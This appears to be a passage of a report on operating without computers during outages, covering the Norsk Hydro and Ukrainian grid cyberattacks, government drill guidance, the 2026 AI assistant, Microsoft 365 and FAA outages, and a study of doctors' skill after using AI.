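The hospital in Vermont worked on paper for about a month, but only by postponing much of its care. Manual work sustained more of the normal operations at Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminum producer hit by ransomware in March 2019, and at three Ukrainian electricity companies hacked in December 2015. Most of Hydro's extrusion plants were back to at least 80% of normal output within ten days. The Ukrainian companies restored power within hours, then ran their networks under restrictions for at least nine weeks.

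Both had equipment that people could still work by hand and staff who knew how, apparently more by luck than by planning. US and British agencies now advise companies to practice working without their computers. Few rules require it, and there is little evidence on how much it helps.

### Norsk Hydro in 2019

A cyber-attack struck Norsk Hydro early on Tuesday 19 March and affected IT systems in most of its business areas. The company switched to manual operations "as far as possible", according to Meyer (2019) in *Aluminum Giant Norsk Hydro Targeted by ‘Extensive Cyber-Attack’*.

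Four of Norsk Hydro's five business areas kept production close to normal. These four generate electricity, refine bauxite, smelt aluminum and roll it into sheet. The company later said this output had depended on "work-intensive workarounds and manual procedures".

The fifth area, Extruded Solutions, did much worse. Its workers push heated aluminum through a shaped die to make long parts such as window frames. The table gives its output as a share of normal, taken from Norsk Hydro's updates, including *Update on cyber attack March 26* (2019).

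| Date in 2019 | Most extrusion units | Building Systems unit |
|---|---|---|
| 21 March | About 50% | Included in the 50% |
| 26 March | 70–80% | Almost at a standstill |
| 28 March | 80–85% | 40–50% |
| 5 April | About 90% | About 75% |

Much of the difference between the business areas probably came from how much information each needed to keep running. A smelter makes much the same metal every day, and workers can keep it going without knowing who will buy it. An extrusion plant makes parts to order, so press operators have to know which die to fit, which alloy to use and how many lengths to cut. Building Systems supplies parts for windows and facades, and has to match many different ones to each project. Norsk Hydro's *Update on cyber attack March 27* reported that this unit had restarted production only the day before, a week after the attack.

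Plants worked from paper orders, and press reports described retired workers returning to some plants to show colleagues the older methods. Nobody seems to have published how many plants relied on these retirees, or what output would have been without them.

If output rose steadily between the dates in the table, most extrusion units averaged about 77% of normal from 21 March to 5 April and lost the equivalent of 3.4 days' production. They lost up to two more days' production on 19 and 20 March. With 10% spare capacity, they would have needed 34 days to make up the 3.4 days alone.

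Like Maersk's 80%, the 77% figure is a weak measure of manual operation because it includes work done with restored software. Norsk Hydro was already restoring its IT systems by 26 March. The 50% figure from 21 March, two days after the attack, is probably a better guide to what the plants could do by hand. The company was also supplying some customers from stock at that point, so deliveries may have held up better than production.

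Argus Media's *Hydro to review strategy after 1Q earnings plunge* reported that sales of extruded products fell 8% in the first quarter, to 333,000 tonnes. The attack probably caused only part of that fall. By the estimate above, most extrusion units lost three to five days of a 90-day quarter, or 3% to 5%. The stoppage in Building Systems would add to that loss, and weaker demand may explain the rest.

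### What the attack cost Hydro

In its third-quarter 2019 report, Norsk Hydro put the cost at 550 million to 650 million Norwegian kroner in the first half of the year, with limited effects after that. ProgramBusiness converted this to $64 million to $75 million and reported how much of it fell on Extruded Solutions.

| Period in 2019 | Extruded Solutions (NOK million) | Rest of the company | Total |
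|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 250–300 | About 50 | 300–350 |
| April to June | 150–200 | About 100 | 250–300 |
| Both quarters | 400–500 | About 150 | 550–650 |

Manual work kept output close to normal in the rest of Hydro and protected sales, but it was expensive. Those businesses still bore about 25% of the company's total cost, mostly in the second quarter, after the worst of the disruption. Overtime and computer repairs are likely reasons, though Hydro's figures don't separate them.

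A week after the attack, Norsk Hydro estimated that the first full week had cost it NOK 300–350 million. It later gave the same range for the whole quarter, which included 13 days of disruption. Either the first estimate was too high or the following days added little. By the third quarter, the company had recognized only NOK 33 million in insurance compensation, though it expected more. Norsk Hydro described operations as largely back to normal at the end of June, about 15 weeks after the attack.

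### Ukraine in 2015

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, attackers took control of the software at three regional electricity companies and used it to open circuit breakers, the heavy switches that connect and disconnect parts of the network. The attacks were within 30 minutes of one another. About 225,000 customers lost power, according to CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*.

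The attackers also tried to slow the recovery. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by SANS, a security training institute, and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's information-sharing center, reports that they wiped operators' computers and flooded a call center with thousands of calls. They also loaded malicious software onto the devices that pass commands from the control room to the substations, so operators could no longer close the breakers remotely, even from a repaired control room.

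The breakers still worked, and crews closed them by hand after driving to the substations. At Kyivoblenergo, one of the three companies, the substations were off for three hours. A Ukrainian news report cited by SANS and E-ISAC put the outage in another region at six hours.

SANS and E-ISAC count at least 27 substations across the three companies and suspect that the true number is higher. Kyivoblenergo listed 30 of its own, so the total must be higher if its report is right.

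It is also unclear how long the companies went without full remote control. All three were still running "under constrained operations" when CISA published its account on 25 February 2016, 64 days after the attack, so the period lasted at least about nine weeks. "Constrained" may mean that some substations had remote control again while others did not. The damaged communication devices were beyond recovery, and the companies had to replace them. SANS and E-ISAC advise other utilities to consider how many spares they need.

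Working this way for nine weeks takes far more people than closing the breakers once. Staffing one post around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, or slightly more than four people on 40-hour weeks. Thirty substations would need about 126 people, before allowing for sickness or holidays. The companies may have managed with fewer by sending crews from one site to another, though this would have slowed their response to new faults.

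Manual operation had a security advantage too. An intruder in the control room cannot reopen a breaker while it accepts no remote commands. SANS and E-ISAC recommend that utilities prepare to cut off automated control and work only by hand when they suspect an intruder.

The evidence is fairly good but incomplete. CISA and its partners interviewed staff at six Ukrainian organizations but could not independently examine the technical evidence. SANS staff saw some of that evidence separately. Neither account measures how well the crews worked or records whether anyone was hurt.

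The outage was also small. The attackers hit regional distribution networks, so crews could reconnect their lines to a national grid that was still running. If the national grid had collapsed, operators would have had to restart power stations and add customers gradually while keeping supply and demand in balance. Closing breakers by hand would have been only a small part of that much more tightly coupled task.

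### Planning or luck?

Hydro's presses and Ukraine's breakers had controls that people could operate by hand on site. Maersk's automated terminal in Rotterdam may have had no equivalent. Staff at Hydro and in Ukraine also remembered how to use their manual controls, as did the older workers at Colonial.

Local knowledge also helped. Before a crew closes a breaker, it has to know which line the breaker feeds and whether anyone is working on that line. Norsk Hydro reported "a lot of workarounds and local variations from plant to plant" in early April, which suggests that each plant found its own way of coping. The people beside a substation or a press know enough to run it for a while, but Delta's crew schedulers could not rely on local knowledge because they needed information from across the airline.

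Little of this looks like preparation for a cyberattack. Engineers fit local controls to breakers mainly for maintenance and testing. SANS and E-ISAC point out that the three Ukrainian companies were attractive targets because they had automated enough for someone to open many breakers remotely. The companies had kept the older manual controls when they added remote ones, and they still employed crews who used them. Hydro had retired workers to call on because the change to computers had happened within their lifetimes. There is no public sign that Hydro or the Ukrainian companies had rehearsed a total loss of their systems.

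Managers still deserve some credit for keeping the crews and hand controls when removing them might have saved money, even if hackers were not the reason. But if manual operation survives only by accident, a company can lose it unintentionally, for instance when it buys new equipment with no local controls or when its last experienced worker leaves. Attackers can also change their methods. SANS and E-ISAC warn that a later attack could damage the equipment itself, and then there might be no working breaker to close.

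### US advice to practice manual operation

In May 2025 CISA, the FBI, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Energy issued *Primary Mitigations to Reduce Cyber Threats to Operational Technology*, a short list of protections for operational technology (OT), the equipment and software that control physical processes. It tells operators to "practice and maintain the ability to operate OT systems manually" and to routinely test their standby systems, software backups and recovery plans.

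All of this is non-binding advice, unlike the federal rule that requires pipeline operators to test a communication plan for manual operation. It also doesn't specify how often to practice or how much output to aim for.

CISA went into more detail in May 2026 with an initiative called CI Fortify. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the agency wants operators to be able to run their vital systems while cut off from all outside networks "for weeks to months". An isolated plant can still use its own control software, so CISA also advises operators to practice switching to manual operation in case isolation fails and the attackers disable the equipment. The law firm Crowell & Moring reads this as a call for written plans, drills, and tabletop exercises, in which managers talk through an imagined emergency.

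Joint guidance from Australia, the United States and other countries followed in July. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) warns that isolation will itself trigger manual processes, because systems that normally exchange data no longer can. It advises operators to test isolating all their vital systems, since testing only one may miss something it depends on, and to keep a paper copy of the plan.

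The guidance also asks operators to identify the customers who most need their service and set a delivery target for them, such as megawatts of power or gallons of water a day. This improves on the pipeline and hospital rules because it gives operators something to measure in a drill. A utility that has promised 40 megawatts to a hospital and a water plant can test whether its crews can deliver that much, and for how many days.

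Manual operation will not work equally well in every sector. Nick Andersen, then CISA's acting director, told reporters that energy and transport companies can choose which customers to supply when capacity is short, but that water systems are not designed to do so.

It is hard to tell whether operators are following the advice. In May 2026, CISA had begun its first few assessments of operators, including their ability to run in isolation, but no results seem to be public. The agency's regional offices, which are supposed to help with this work, had lost many staff to layoffs, retirements and forced moves. The administration had approved 329 new hires across the agency, but Alger later reported in *CISA Cuts Critical Infrastructure Security Resources* that CISA would reduce its services for critical infrastructure.

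Greig (2026) reported in *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* that an industry coalition urged CISA in October 2026 to set compulsory security standards for operational technology in federal agencies. The coalition cited recent attacks on hundreds of water systems in at least 12 states. Many of the affected devices had default passwords or none, or should not have been on the internet. The proposal was mainly about preventing such attacks rather than working by hand after one succeeds. Geller (2026) reported in *Infrastructure security alliance tells CEOs to prioritize assets, test response and recovery* that a trade group for infrastructure operators advised chief executives in November to test their response and recovery.

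### Paper plans in Britain

In October 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised firms to keep contingency plans on paper. The BBC's *Cyber attack contingency plans should be put on paper, firms told* reported that the plans should cover how teams will communicate without work email, and other ways of working without computers. Such a plan could have helped Maersk's emergency team in 2017.

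At the same time, UK ministers wrote to chief executives asking them to "plan and exercise how you would continue operations" and rebuild after a destructive attack. Companies that ignore the request face no penalty. A company that writes a plan also needs enough trained people and machines with hand controls to carry it out.

According to a letter reported in Infrastructure Intelligence's *Government urges industry to make cyber-security a priority*, organizations recover better when they have planned and rehearsed. That is plausible but difficult to prove. Companies that rehearse probably also have better backups and more IT staff, so a faster recovery might have little to do with the rehearsal. A convincing study would need to compare similar companies in the same outage and measure how much their staff delivered by hand.

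The tone was more urgent by November 2026, when NCSC's *Cyber chief* warned that Britain would face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years and called for urgent investment in resilience. The same month, Kelly (2026) reported in *Government slammed for ‘complacent’ cyber resilience stance* that members of Parliament considered the country unprepared, after a House of Lords committee criticized the government's preparations. These are informed opinions about readiness, but they don't show how many companies have written a paper plan or how many have tried to use one.

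### Compulsory training and testing

The US Navy stopped teaching its officers to navigate by the stars in the mid-2000s, when satellite navigation seemed to have made the skill unnecessary. It brought the training back for ships' navigators in 2011, and the Naval Academy resumed basic lessons in 2015. One reason was that an enemy might jam the satellite signals or attack the systems that receive them.

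Celestial navigation is a good example of degraded operation. A navigator uses a sextant to measure the angle between a star and the horizon, notes the exact time, and looks up the star's position in an almanac. This gives a line on the chart, and the ship must be somewhere along it. Sightings of two or three stars give lines that cross at the ship's position. Satellite navigation is accurate to a few meters. A skilled navigator with a sextant can get within a mile or two, which is accurate enough to cross an ocean but not to enter a harbor. The method doesn't work under cloud.

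The Navy's experience also shows that an organization can recover a lost skill. Merchant officers had kept learning celestial navigation, so teachers and textbooks were still available. A company whose manual methods existed only in its own workers' heads would find them harder to recover. The lessons are compulsory on those courses, but there seem to be no public figures on how accurately the people who took them can still fix a position a few years later.

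The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to test their continuity and recovery plans for computer systems at least once a year, with exemptions for the smallest. The tests must cover cyberattacks and switches from the main systems to backup ones. Selected large firms must also let testers imitate real attackers on their live systems, usually every three years.

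The act does not require anyone to process payments by hand. It relies mainly on backup computers and quick repair, which is sensible because no number of clerks could do the work fast enough. But a single fault can disable both the main systems and their backups, as the CrowdStrike update did to Delta's applications. The act partly addresses this risk by requiring firms to restore data on systems kept separate from the ones that failed. Supervisors can check whether firms have run their tests, but there is no good public evidence yet on whether firms that test more have shorter outages.

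### The case against drills

Drills take workers away from production, and an operator may have to slow or stop a plant to run one. The Australian Cyber Security Centre acknowledges that isolation takes time and money. Experts quoted in a May 2026 article summarized by daily.dev say the two main barriers are the cost of backup systems and the fact that most operators don't know everything their equipment depends on.

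A simple calculation shows when a drill pays for itself. Let p be the yearly chance of a serious outage, L the loss it would cause, s the share of that loss that practice would prevent, and C the yearly cost of the drills. The drills are worth their cost to the company when:

p × L × s > C

Suppose an outage would cost NOK 600 million, about what Hydro lost, and happens once in 20 years. If practice would prevent a tenth of the loss, the company should spend up to NOK 3 million a year on practice. A four-hour drill for 2,000 workers who each cost NOK 400 an hour would cost NOK 3.2 million, not counting lost production. All these figures except the size of the loss are invented, but they show why a sensible manager might refuse to drill the entire workforce. Drilling 200 people in the plants that matter most would cost a tenth as much and might bring most of the benefit.

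The calculation leaves out losses that fall on other people. Colonial's losses did not include the hours drivers spent looking for gasoline, and most of the losses from a blackout don't fall on the electricity company. A company that counts only its own losses will therefore practice too little from the public's point of view. This is the best argument for making drills compulsory in essential services, but it is much weaker for a firm whose customers can easily go elsewhere.

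Safety is a more serious objection than cost. Manual work brings people closer to hot metal and high voltage, often with fewer alarms and automatic checks. Crews who rarely do it will make more mistakes, as Bainbridge's account of fading skill predicts. Neither Hydro nor the Ukrainian companies seem to have published an accident rate for their weeks of manual work, so the risk to their staff is unclear. The Australian Cyber Security Centre lists other dangers of long isolation, such as missed security updates and memory sticks that carry malware into the plant.

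A drill can also cause an accident. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 began during a test of whether a slowing turbine could power the reactor's cooling pumps until the emergency generators started. Operators had switched off safety systems for the test. Few drills are as dangerous, but the accident is a good reason to practice on a simulator or one small part of a plant before running a drill on the whole plant.

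Some systems were never operable by hand, so there is no manual skill to preserve. Nobody can deliver radiotherapy without the machine, or react to an electrical fault in the fraction of a second that protective equipment takes. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends that operators who cannot fully isolate their vital systems be able to rebuild them quickly, and the same reasoning applies where manual operation is impossible. Drills for these systems should cover stopping safely and making repairs, and the money for manual practice is probably better spent on a second system that doesn't share the first one's faults.

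## Outages of autumn 2026: AI assistants, Microsoft 365 and US air traffic control

A second system is a useful backup only if it keeps working when the first one fails. On 3 September 2026, the competing AI assistants ChatGPT (OpenAI), Claude (Anthropic) and Grok (xAI) had overlapping outages. Nobody has shown that the outages shared a cause, and they seem to have caused little serious harm.

Two larger outages came in November. Microsoft's email and meeting software failed on the 11th, and some firms went back to the telephone. On the 13th, a fault in the US air traffic control network led the government to halt departures nationwide for more than four hours. Some commentators blamed AI for that month's outages, but the best evidence for this concerns failures at banks and a spy agency, not those at Microsoft or in air traffic control.

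### Three assistants down at once

The times below come from the companies' status pages, as reported in CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* and Cornelißen's *Drei Stunden ohne ChatGPT, Claude und Grok* (2026). New York was four hours behind these times.

| Time on 3 September (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 13:23 | Errors rise on several Claude models |
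| 13:30 | Grok's models fail on the web, in mobile apps and in other companies' software |
| 13:41 | Anthropic identifies the cause of its problem |
| Shortly before 15:00 | Errors rise in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool |
| 15:25 | Claude partly recovers |
| 16:06 | Anthropic deploys a fix |
| 16:23 | Anthropic closes the incident |

Claude's outage lasted three hours, but all three assistants had problems at the same time for less than half of that. OpenAI reported no problem for the first hour and a half, so a Claude user who switched to ChatGPT immediately could probably have kept working until about 15:00.

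Anthropic called its problem an "infrastructure issue" and did not name an outside supplier. According to Cornelißen, OpenAI's incident history listed no cause. Some press reports blamed simultaneous trouble at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, and at Microsoft's Azure cloud. But CircleID noted that neither company was reporting a major incident when journalists checked. A shared supplier could still have had a fault that no public status page recorded.

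Coincidence is more plausible if outages are frequent, and Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, described them as common. If each assistant had two three-hour outages a month at random times, ChatGPT and Grok would both overlap with the same Claude outage about once in 150 years. With ten outages a month each, this would happen about every 15 months. These outage rates are invented to show how much the chance of coincidence depends on frequency. Outages probably also cluster in working hours, when more people use the assistants and engineers release more changes, which makes overlaps more likely.

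### A rival assistant as a backup

Many teams plan to switch to a competitor if their usual assistant fails. Suppose each of two assistants is down for 1% of a 2,000-hour working year, or 20 hours. If their failures are independent, both are down together for 1% of 1% of the year, which is 12 minutes. If a tenth of each one's downtime has a shared cause, such as a common supplier, both are down together for about 2 hours and 10 minutes, or about 11 times as long.

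Customers can also spread an outage by switching from a failed assistant to another and overloading it. This might explain why ChatGPT's trouble started about an hour and a half after the others', but this is a guess.

Cornelißen recommends a backup that runs on separate infrastructure and that the team has already tried and can switch to without changing its code. The most independent choice is a model on the team's own computers. It would be weaker than the leading assistants, but he thinks it would be good enough for completing code, summarizing text and drafting tests. Such a backup is still automated, whereas the manual fallback is a programmer who writes the code unaided.

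### What users lost

On 3 September, users had trouble with Anthropic's chat service, its coding tool, its Cowork product and the API that other companies' software uses to access Claude. After the OpenAI incident, some Codex users had to pair their mobile devices again.

Cornelißen compares this with losing a ticket system, the software that tracks a team's tasks. The team can keep working and fill in the tickets later. But when an AI service fails, a team that has built its working methods around it has to stop part of its work. He still calls a three-hour outage "kein Drama" (no drama) and thinks it doesn't justify rebuilding anything. That seems right for most programming, which is loosely coupled and can wait a few hours. Even a team that did nothing for three hours would lose only 7.5% of a 40-hour week. A company that uses Claude to answer customers could lose more, because some of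 them won't wait.

The assistants did not fail completely either. Anthropic reported "elevated errors", meaning more requests than usual failed but some may still have succeeded. Its notice listed seven Claude models, so any others may have worked normally. Some users complained about Google's Gemini, but Google did not confirm an outage. Models that companies ran on their own machines did not depend on these services.

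Nobody seems to have measured how much work people lost that day or how much they did unaided, so the claim that little harm followed rests mainly on the short duration and the lack of reported damage.

### Natural experiments on losing AI

A sudden outage or ban lets economists study how much people depend on AI, because users lose access for reasons unrelated to their own work. The best-known studies date from 2023 and 2024, when people used ChatGPT mostly to answer questions in a chat window, so they are now more useful as history than as a guide to current losses.

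At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT over privacy, and OpenAI blocked the service there for about four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries who used GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They compared how the Italians' output changed after the ban with how output changed in the other countries.

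Italian programmers' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days and then recovered, a loss of about one day's work. But Italians also made more use of tools for getting around internet blocks, so some of the recovery may have come from regaining access to ChatGPT rather than learning to manage without it. Some of the initial fall may have been time spent looking for a way around the block. A 50% fall is also hard to attribute to the loss of ChatGPT alone, because it had been released only four months earlier.

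The same economists later studied more than 36,000 GitHub users and found a more mixed effect. Less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better code after the ban, possibly because they had been losing time to poor answers from ChatGPT. Experienced programmers became less productive at routine tasks. The larger study gives little support to the idea that everyone's output halves without AI.

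Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao studied stock trading during ChatGPT outages. Trading volume fell significantly, and fell more for companies that had released news just before or during the outage. Prices also moved less in response to trades, which suggests fewer well-informed investors were trading. Some investors were evidently using ChatGPT to interpret news, and at least some of them waited or gave up when they couldn't. The study doesn't show whether they had lost the ability to read a company's announcement themselves.

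A similar study of the 3 September outages would be useful, since programmers now give whole tasks to tools such as Claude Code and Codex. The outages were not confined to one country, so researchers would need a different comparison, such as between programmers who used the affected assistants heavily and those who rarely used them.

### Microsoft 365 and the telephone

On 11 November, a global outage interrupted Microsoft 365, which includes Outlook email, Teams meetings and the AI assistant Copilot. Some services were down or degraded for several days. Microsoft blamed the outage partly on a failure during a recent server upgrade, according to The Vindicator's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026). The company traced the failure to a "latent defect" in a network fix it began deploying in the summer. A latent defect is a fault that has no effect until something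 triggers it, like the error that was in CrowdStrike's software for five months before the 2024 crash.

Kerner (2026) reported in *When Microsoft went down, the phone picked up the slack* that some firms kept in touch with customers and partners by phone. The outage also disrupted businesses that were not Microsoft customers, since a firm with working email still can't get an email reply from a supplier whose email is down.

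The telephone is a manual fallback that needs no training, but its capacity is low. If a firm has to tell 200 customers about a late delivery, one person can email them all in a few minutes. Phoning them at five minutes a call would take nearly 17 hours, or about half a working day for four people. Staff also can't send a contract or a spreadsheet over a phone call.

The phone works as a backup only if it doesn't depend on the software that failed. Many companies now make their calls through Teams, and staff often keep phone numbers in Outlook. A firm that did both could have had the same trouble as Maersk's emergency team, although by 2026 most employees could use their own mobiles.

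### The ground stop of 13 November

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) directs US air traffic. Towers handle planes at airports, approach controllers handle them nearby, and 22 regional centers handle them between airports. A telecommunications network connects each center to remote radio sites, which its controllers use to talk to distant planes. If the network fails, the controller and pilot can't hear each other, even if the radios on the plane and on the ground still work.

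According to the FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop*, the technical problem began at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time, and the agency stopped departures "out of an abundance of caution". Officials gave more detail the next day, as Bohrer and D'Innocenzio (2026) reported in *Why a problem on the ground can affect flights*. A contractor had been replacing old copper wire with fiber at a remote site. The network then received more than 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, which overloaded it and caused intermittent gaps in radio and radar. The FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, said that radio problems had affected as many as 17 of the 22 centers.

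On 30 November the contractor, L3Harris, blamed an incompatibility between two types of network router, which the switch to fiber had made worse. The incompatibility set off a "flooding" of messages. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which made one of the devices L3Harris had installed, replied that its device "did not fail" (Burke, 2026, *L3Harris Technologies*). *L3Harris Says Router Incompatibility Triggered FAA Nationwide Ground Stop* (EconoTimes, 2026) cited a Washington Post report in which an unnamed person familiar with the inquiry said that investigators had not reached a final conclusion about the cause.

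The people explaining the failure also had a stake in how it was explained. Sean Duffy, the transportation secretary, stressed the age of the equipment while asking Congress for more money to replace it. Old equipment may well have contributed to the failure, but L3Harris's account suggests that the work of replacing it did too.

#### Planes already in the air

Halting departures kept planes on the ground safe, but it did not help those already flying. Duffy said those planes landed safely using "well-known procedures". Airlines diverted many flights to other airports.

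Crews had several ways to manage with poor communications. John Hansman, an aeronautics professor at MIT, said that pilots can talk directly to nearby planes by radio, and that onboard equipment shows them where those planes are. A tower that loses its radio can use a bright light to signal whether it is safe to descend. Many planes also carry satellite phones. These methods don't need the FAA's ground network, so the fault did not disable them.

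Controllers can also keep planes apart without radar by asking pilots to report their positions and leaving much larger gaps, often ten minutes between planes on the same route. A jet at 480 knots covers 80 nautical miles in that time, while controllers with radar typically need a gap of only 5. By this rough comparison, a route without radar can carry at most a sixteenth as many planes. The method also requires reliable communication with pilots, which kept failing.

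Five centers may have had no trouble, so the FAA could in theory have let flights continue in those regions. Michael McCormick, a former FAA manager, said that would have been difficult because in a "rolling outage" the fault could affect one center, clear up, and then appear at another. A plane might have taken off under a working center and arrived at one that had just lost its radios. Like Colonial's managers in 2021, the FAA stopped everything partly because it could not tell which parts were safe.

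#### What the stop cost

The nationwide ground stop lasted four and a half hours, according to 102.5 The Bone's *Routers’ ‘incompatibility’ was cause of nationwide ground stop, FAA contractor says* (2026), and was the longest since the attacks of 11 September 2001. Other reports put its length at about five hours. The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* (2026) reported more than 18,000 disrupted flights and 1.5 million affected passengers over three days. Airlines canceled nearly 10,000 flights.

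Many of those cancellations must have come after the stop ended. If US airlines normally start about 1,500 flights an hour in the afternoon and evening, the stop held up roughly 6,750. Airlines canceled about 1.5 times that many, even though some of the held flights presumably left late. As in Delta's 2024 outage, planes and crews were in the wrong places for their next flights. A safe stop of a few hours can therefore cause several days of disruption in a tightly coupled operation.

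In September, a main FAA circuit in the Northeast failed while the backup fiber line was severed, according to *Telecom Failure Disrupts Northeast Air Traffic* (Ryan, 2026). Railroad construction workers had accidentally cut the backup. A third line on a different route might have prevented that outage, but it probably would not have helped in November, because the flood of messages spread through the network itself.

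### Did AI cause the November outages?

United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency (NSA) also had failures within days, on 16 or 17 November. The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the recent outages were linked or that attackers had caused them. The causes reported so far differ a good deal.

| Outage | Reported cause | Evidence that AI played a part |
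|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365, 11 November | Defect in a network fix | None in Microsoft's reported explanation |
| Air traffic control, 13 November | Incompatible routers, after a change from copper to fiber | None in L3Harris's or the FAA's explanation |
| JPMorgan Chase, 16 November | Software bug | A senator's office blames a botched security patch, in a rush that AI caused |
| NSA, 17 November | Botched security patch, according to the same office | The same |

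In *Yes, all these tech outages are absolutely related*, Allen (2026), an engineer at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, blames the outages on enthusiasm for AI. He argues that the hype has led executives to make bad decisions and government officials to weaken security, and that programmers who rely on AI are losing skill. He admits that he has approved code he should have reviewed more carefully.

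His admission is credible evidence that careless review happens, but it doesn't link AI-written code to any particular outage. The ground stop counts against his claim that the failures are all related, because its reported cause involved routers and a new cable. Microsoft's defect fits his argument better, because it was in a network change and went unnoticed for months. But programmers made mistakes like that long before AI, and Microsoft's reported explanation doesn't include who or what wrote the fix.

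There is better evidence that AI contributed indirectly. AI models now find security flaws quickly, and companies rush to fix them before attackers can use similar models to exploit them. Forlini (2026) reported in *'A failure of implementation'* that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked botched patches to both the NSA's outage and those at the banks. Bank chief executives and the NSA reportedly told Congress the same thing. If so, the explanation comes from the organizations that had the outages, though they may also find it less embarrassing to blame "AI-driven patches" than poor testing.

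The patching workload has grown. Bank of America said in October that it had hired 1,000 contractors, in addition to 3,000 of its own staff, to patch flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model. Nikesh Arora, who runs the security company Palo Alto Networks, also attributed some of the outages to a "deluge of patches".

More patches can cause more outages even if each patch is as reliable as before. Suppose one patch in 1,000 causes a serious failure. A company that installs 50 patches a month can expect a failure every 20 months, and a company that installs 500 can expect a failure every two months. If staff also have less time to test each patch, failures will be even more frequent. A staged rollout would limit the damage, but it would leave the machines patched later open to attack for longer.

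Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance considers this a necessary phase. He compares it to closing a bridge to repair a crack, which is disruptive but much better than a collapse. He hopes the number of patches will peak and then fall as companies fix the underlying problems. Until then, companies that patch quickly have more reason to make sure their staff can work through an outage.

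## Whether working with AI weakens unaided skill

Staff can work through an AI outage only if enough of them can still do the job themselves. Deskilling is the loss of that ability, in one person or across a workforce, after automation takes over a task. Trained people may get worse at the task, newcomers may never learn it, and employers may keep fewer staff.

The evidence that working with AI weakens unaided skill is strongest for newcomers. In randomized experiments, people who let AI do a task for them learned less about how to do it. For trained people the evidence is mixed. After their clinics began using AI, Polish doctors found fewer growths when working without it than they had before, but a larger Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Call centers have fewer workers than in 2023 and fewer Americans are studying computer science, but neither trend shows how much work people could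 still do by hand.

### Polish doctors with the AI switched off

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can analyze the camera's video and mark possible growths. A common measure of a doctor's performance is the detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

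Four Polish clinics introduced this software in late 2021 as part of a trial that switched it on or off by date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with those from AI-off days in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

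| | Before AI arrived | Afterwards, AI off | Afterwards, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| At least one adenoma found | 226 | 145 | 186 |
| Detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

The detection rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). That would mean finding an adenoma in about 60 fewer patients per 1,000. After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding one were 31% lower (confidence interval 11% to 47%).

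The doctors found advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, about as often as before, at about 0.06 per colonoscopy. They found eight cancers afterwards, compared with six before. These numbers are too small to be very reassuring.

Marcin Romańczyk, who led the study with Budzyń, told Fortune (2025) that the result surprised him and that he suspected overreliance on AI. In an earlier experiment, doctors moved their eyes less over the screen when the software was on, as if they were waiting for it to point something out.

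### Other explanations for the fall

The study was observational, and the introduction of AI was not the only change that winter. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening program on 1 January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. The study included 1,382 colonoscopies from the second period, up from 795 in the first. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, objected in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that busier, more tired doctors might have had lower detection rates with or without AI.

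The patients also changed. Their median age fell from 62 to 59, and the share of men rose from 38% to 45%. Men have more adenomas, so the larger share of men should have raised the detection rate slightly. Younger patients have fewer, but the age change is probably too small to explain the result. The doctors found adenomas in 36% of patients aged 60 or over and 15% of younger ones, so even if the older group's share had dropped by five percentage points, the overall rate would have fallen by only one. A change in the reasons for examination is harder to rule out, because the clinics had not recorded them for more than a third of patients.

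Chance may also explain part of the drop. The clinics with the highest detection rates before AI had the largest falls afterwards, as would be expected if some of those earlier rates were high by chance. The doctors show the same pattern. The detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, so the five women account for most of the drop.

Tiredness or a different mix of patients would lower detection whether the AI is on or off, while a loss of unaided skill should show mainly when it is off. With the AI on, the detection rate was 3 points lower than before the software was introduced, although this could be due to chance. In 20 earlier trials the software had raised detection by 8 points on average, which would have taken these doctors to about 36%. Something therefore seems to have reduced detection both with and without the AI. This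 doesn't rule out deskilling, because a doctor who has stopped looking carefully will also miss things with the AI on.

Osmani also doubted that people with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. The study counted an average of only 39 AI-assisted colonoscopies per doctor, though it excluded others they did. A change of habit seems more likely than a loss of ability. The difference matters for a manual fallback because a doctor who has become less attentive might recover within days of losing the AI, while one who can no longer recognize a flat adenoma would need retraining.

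In a reply to letters about the study, its lead researchers called their work "hypothesis-generating" and asked for better trials.

### No lasting loss in Norway

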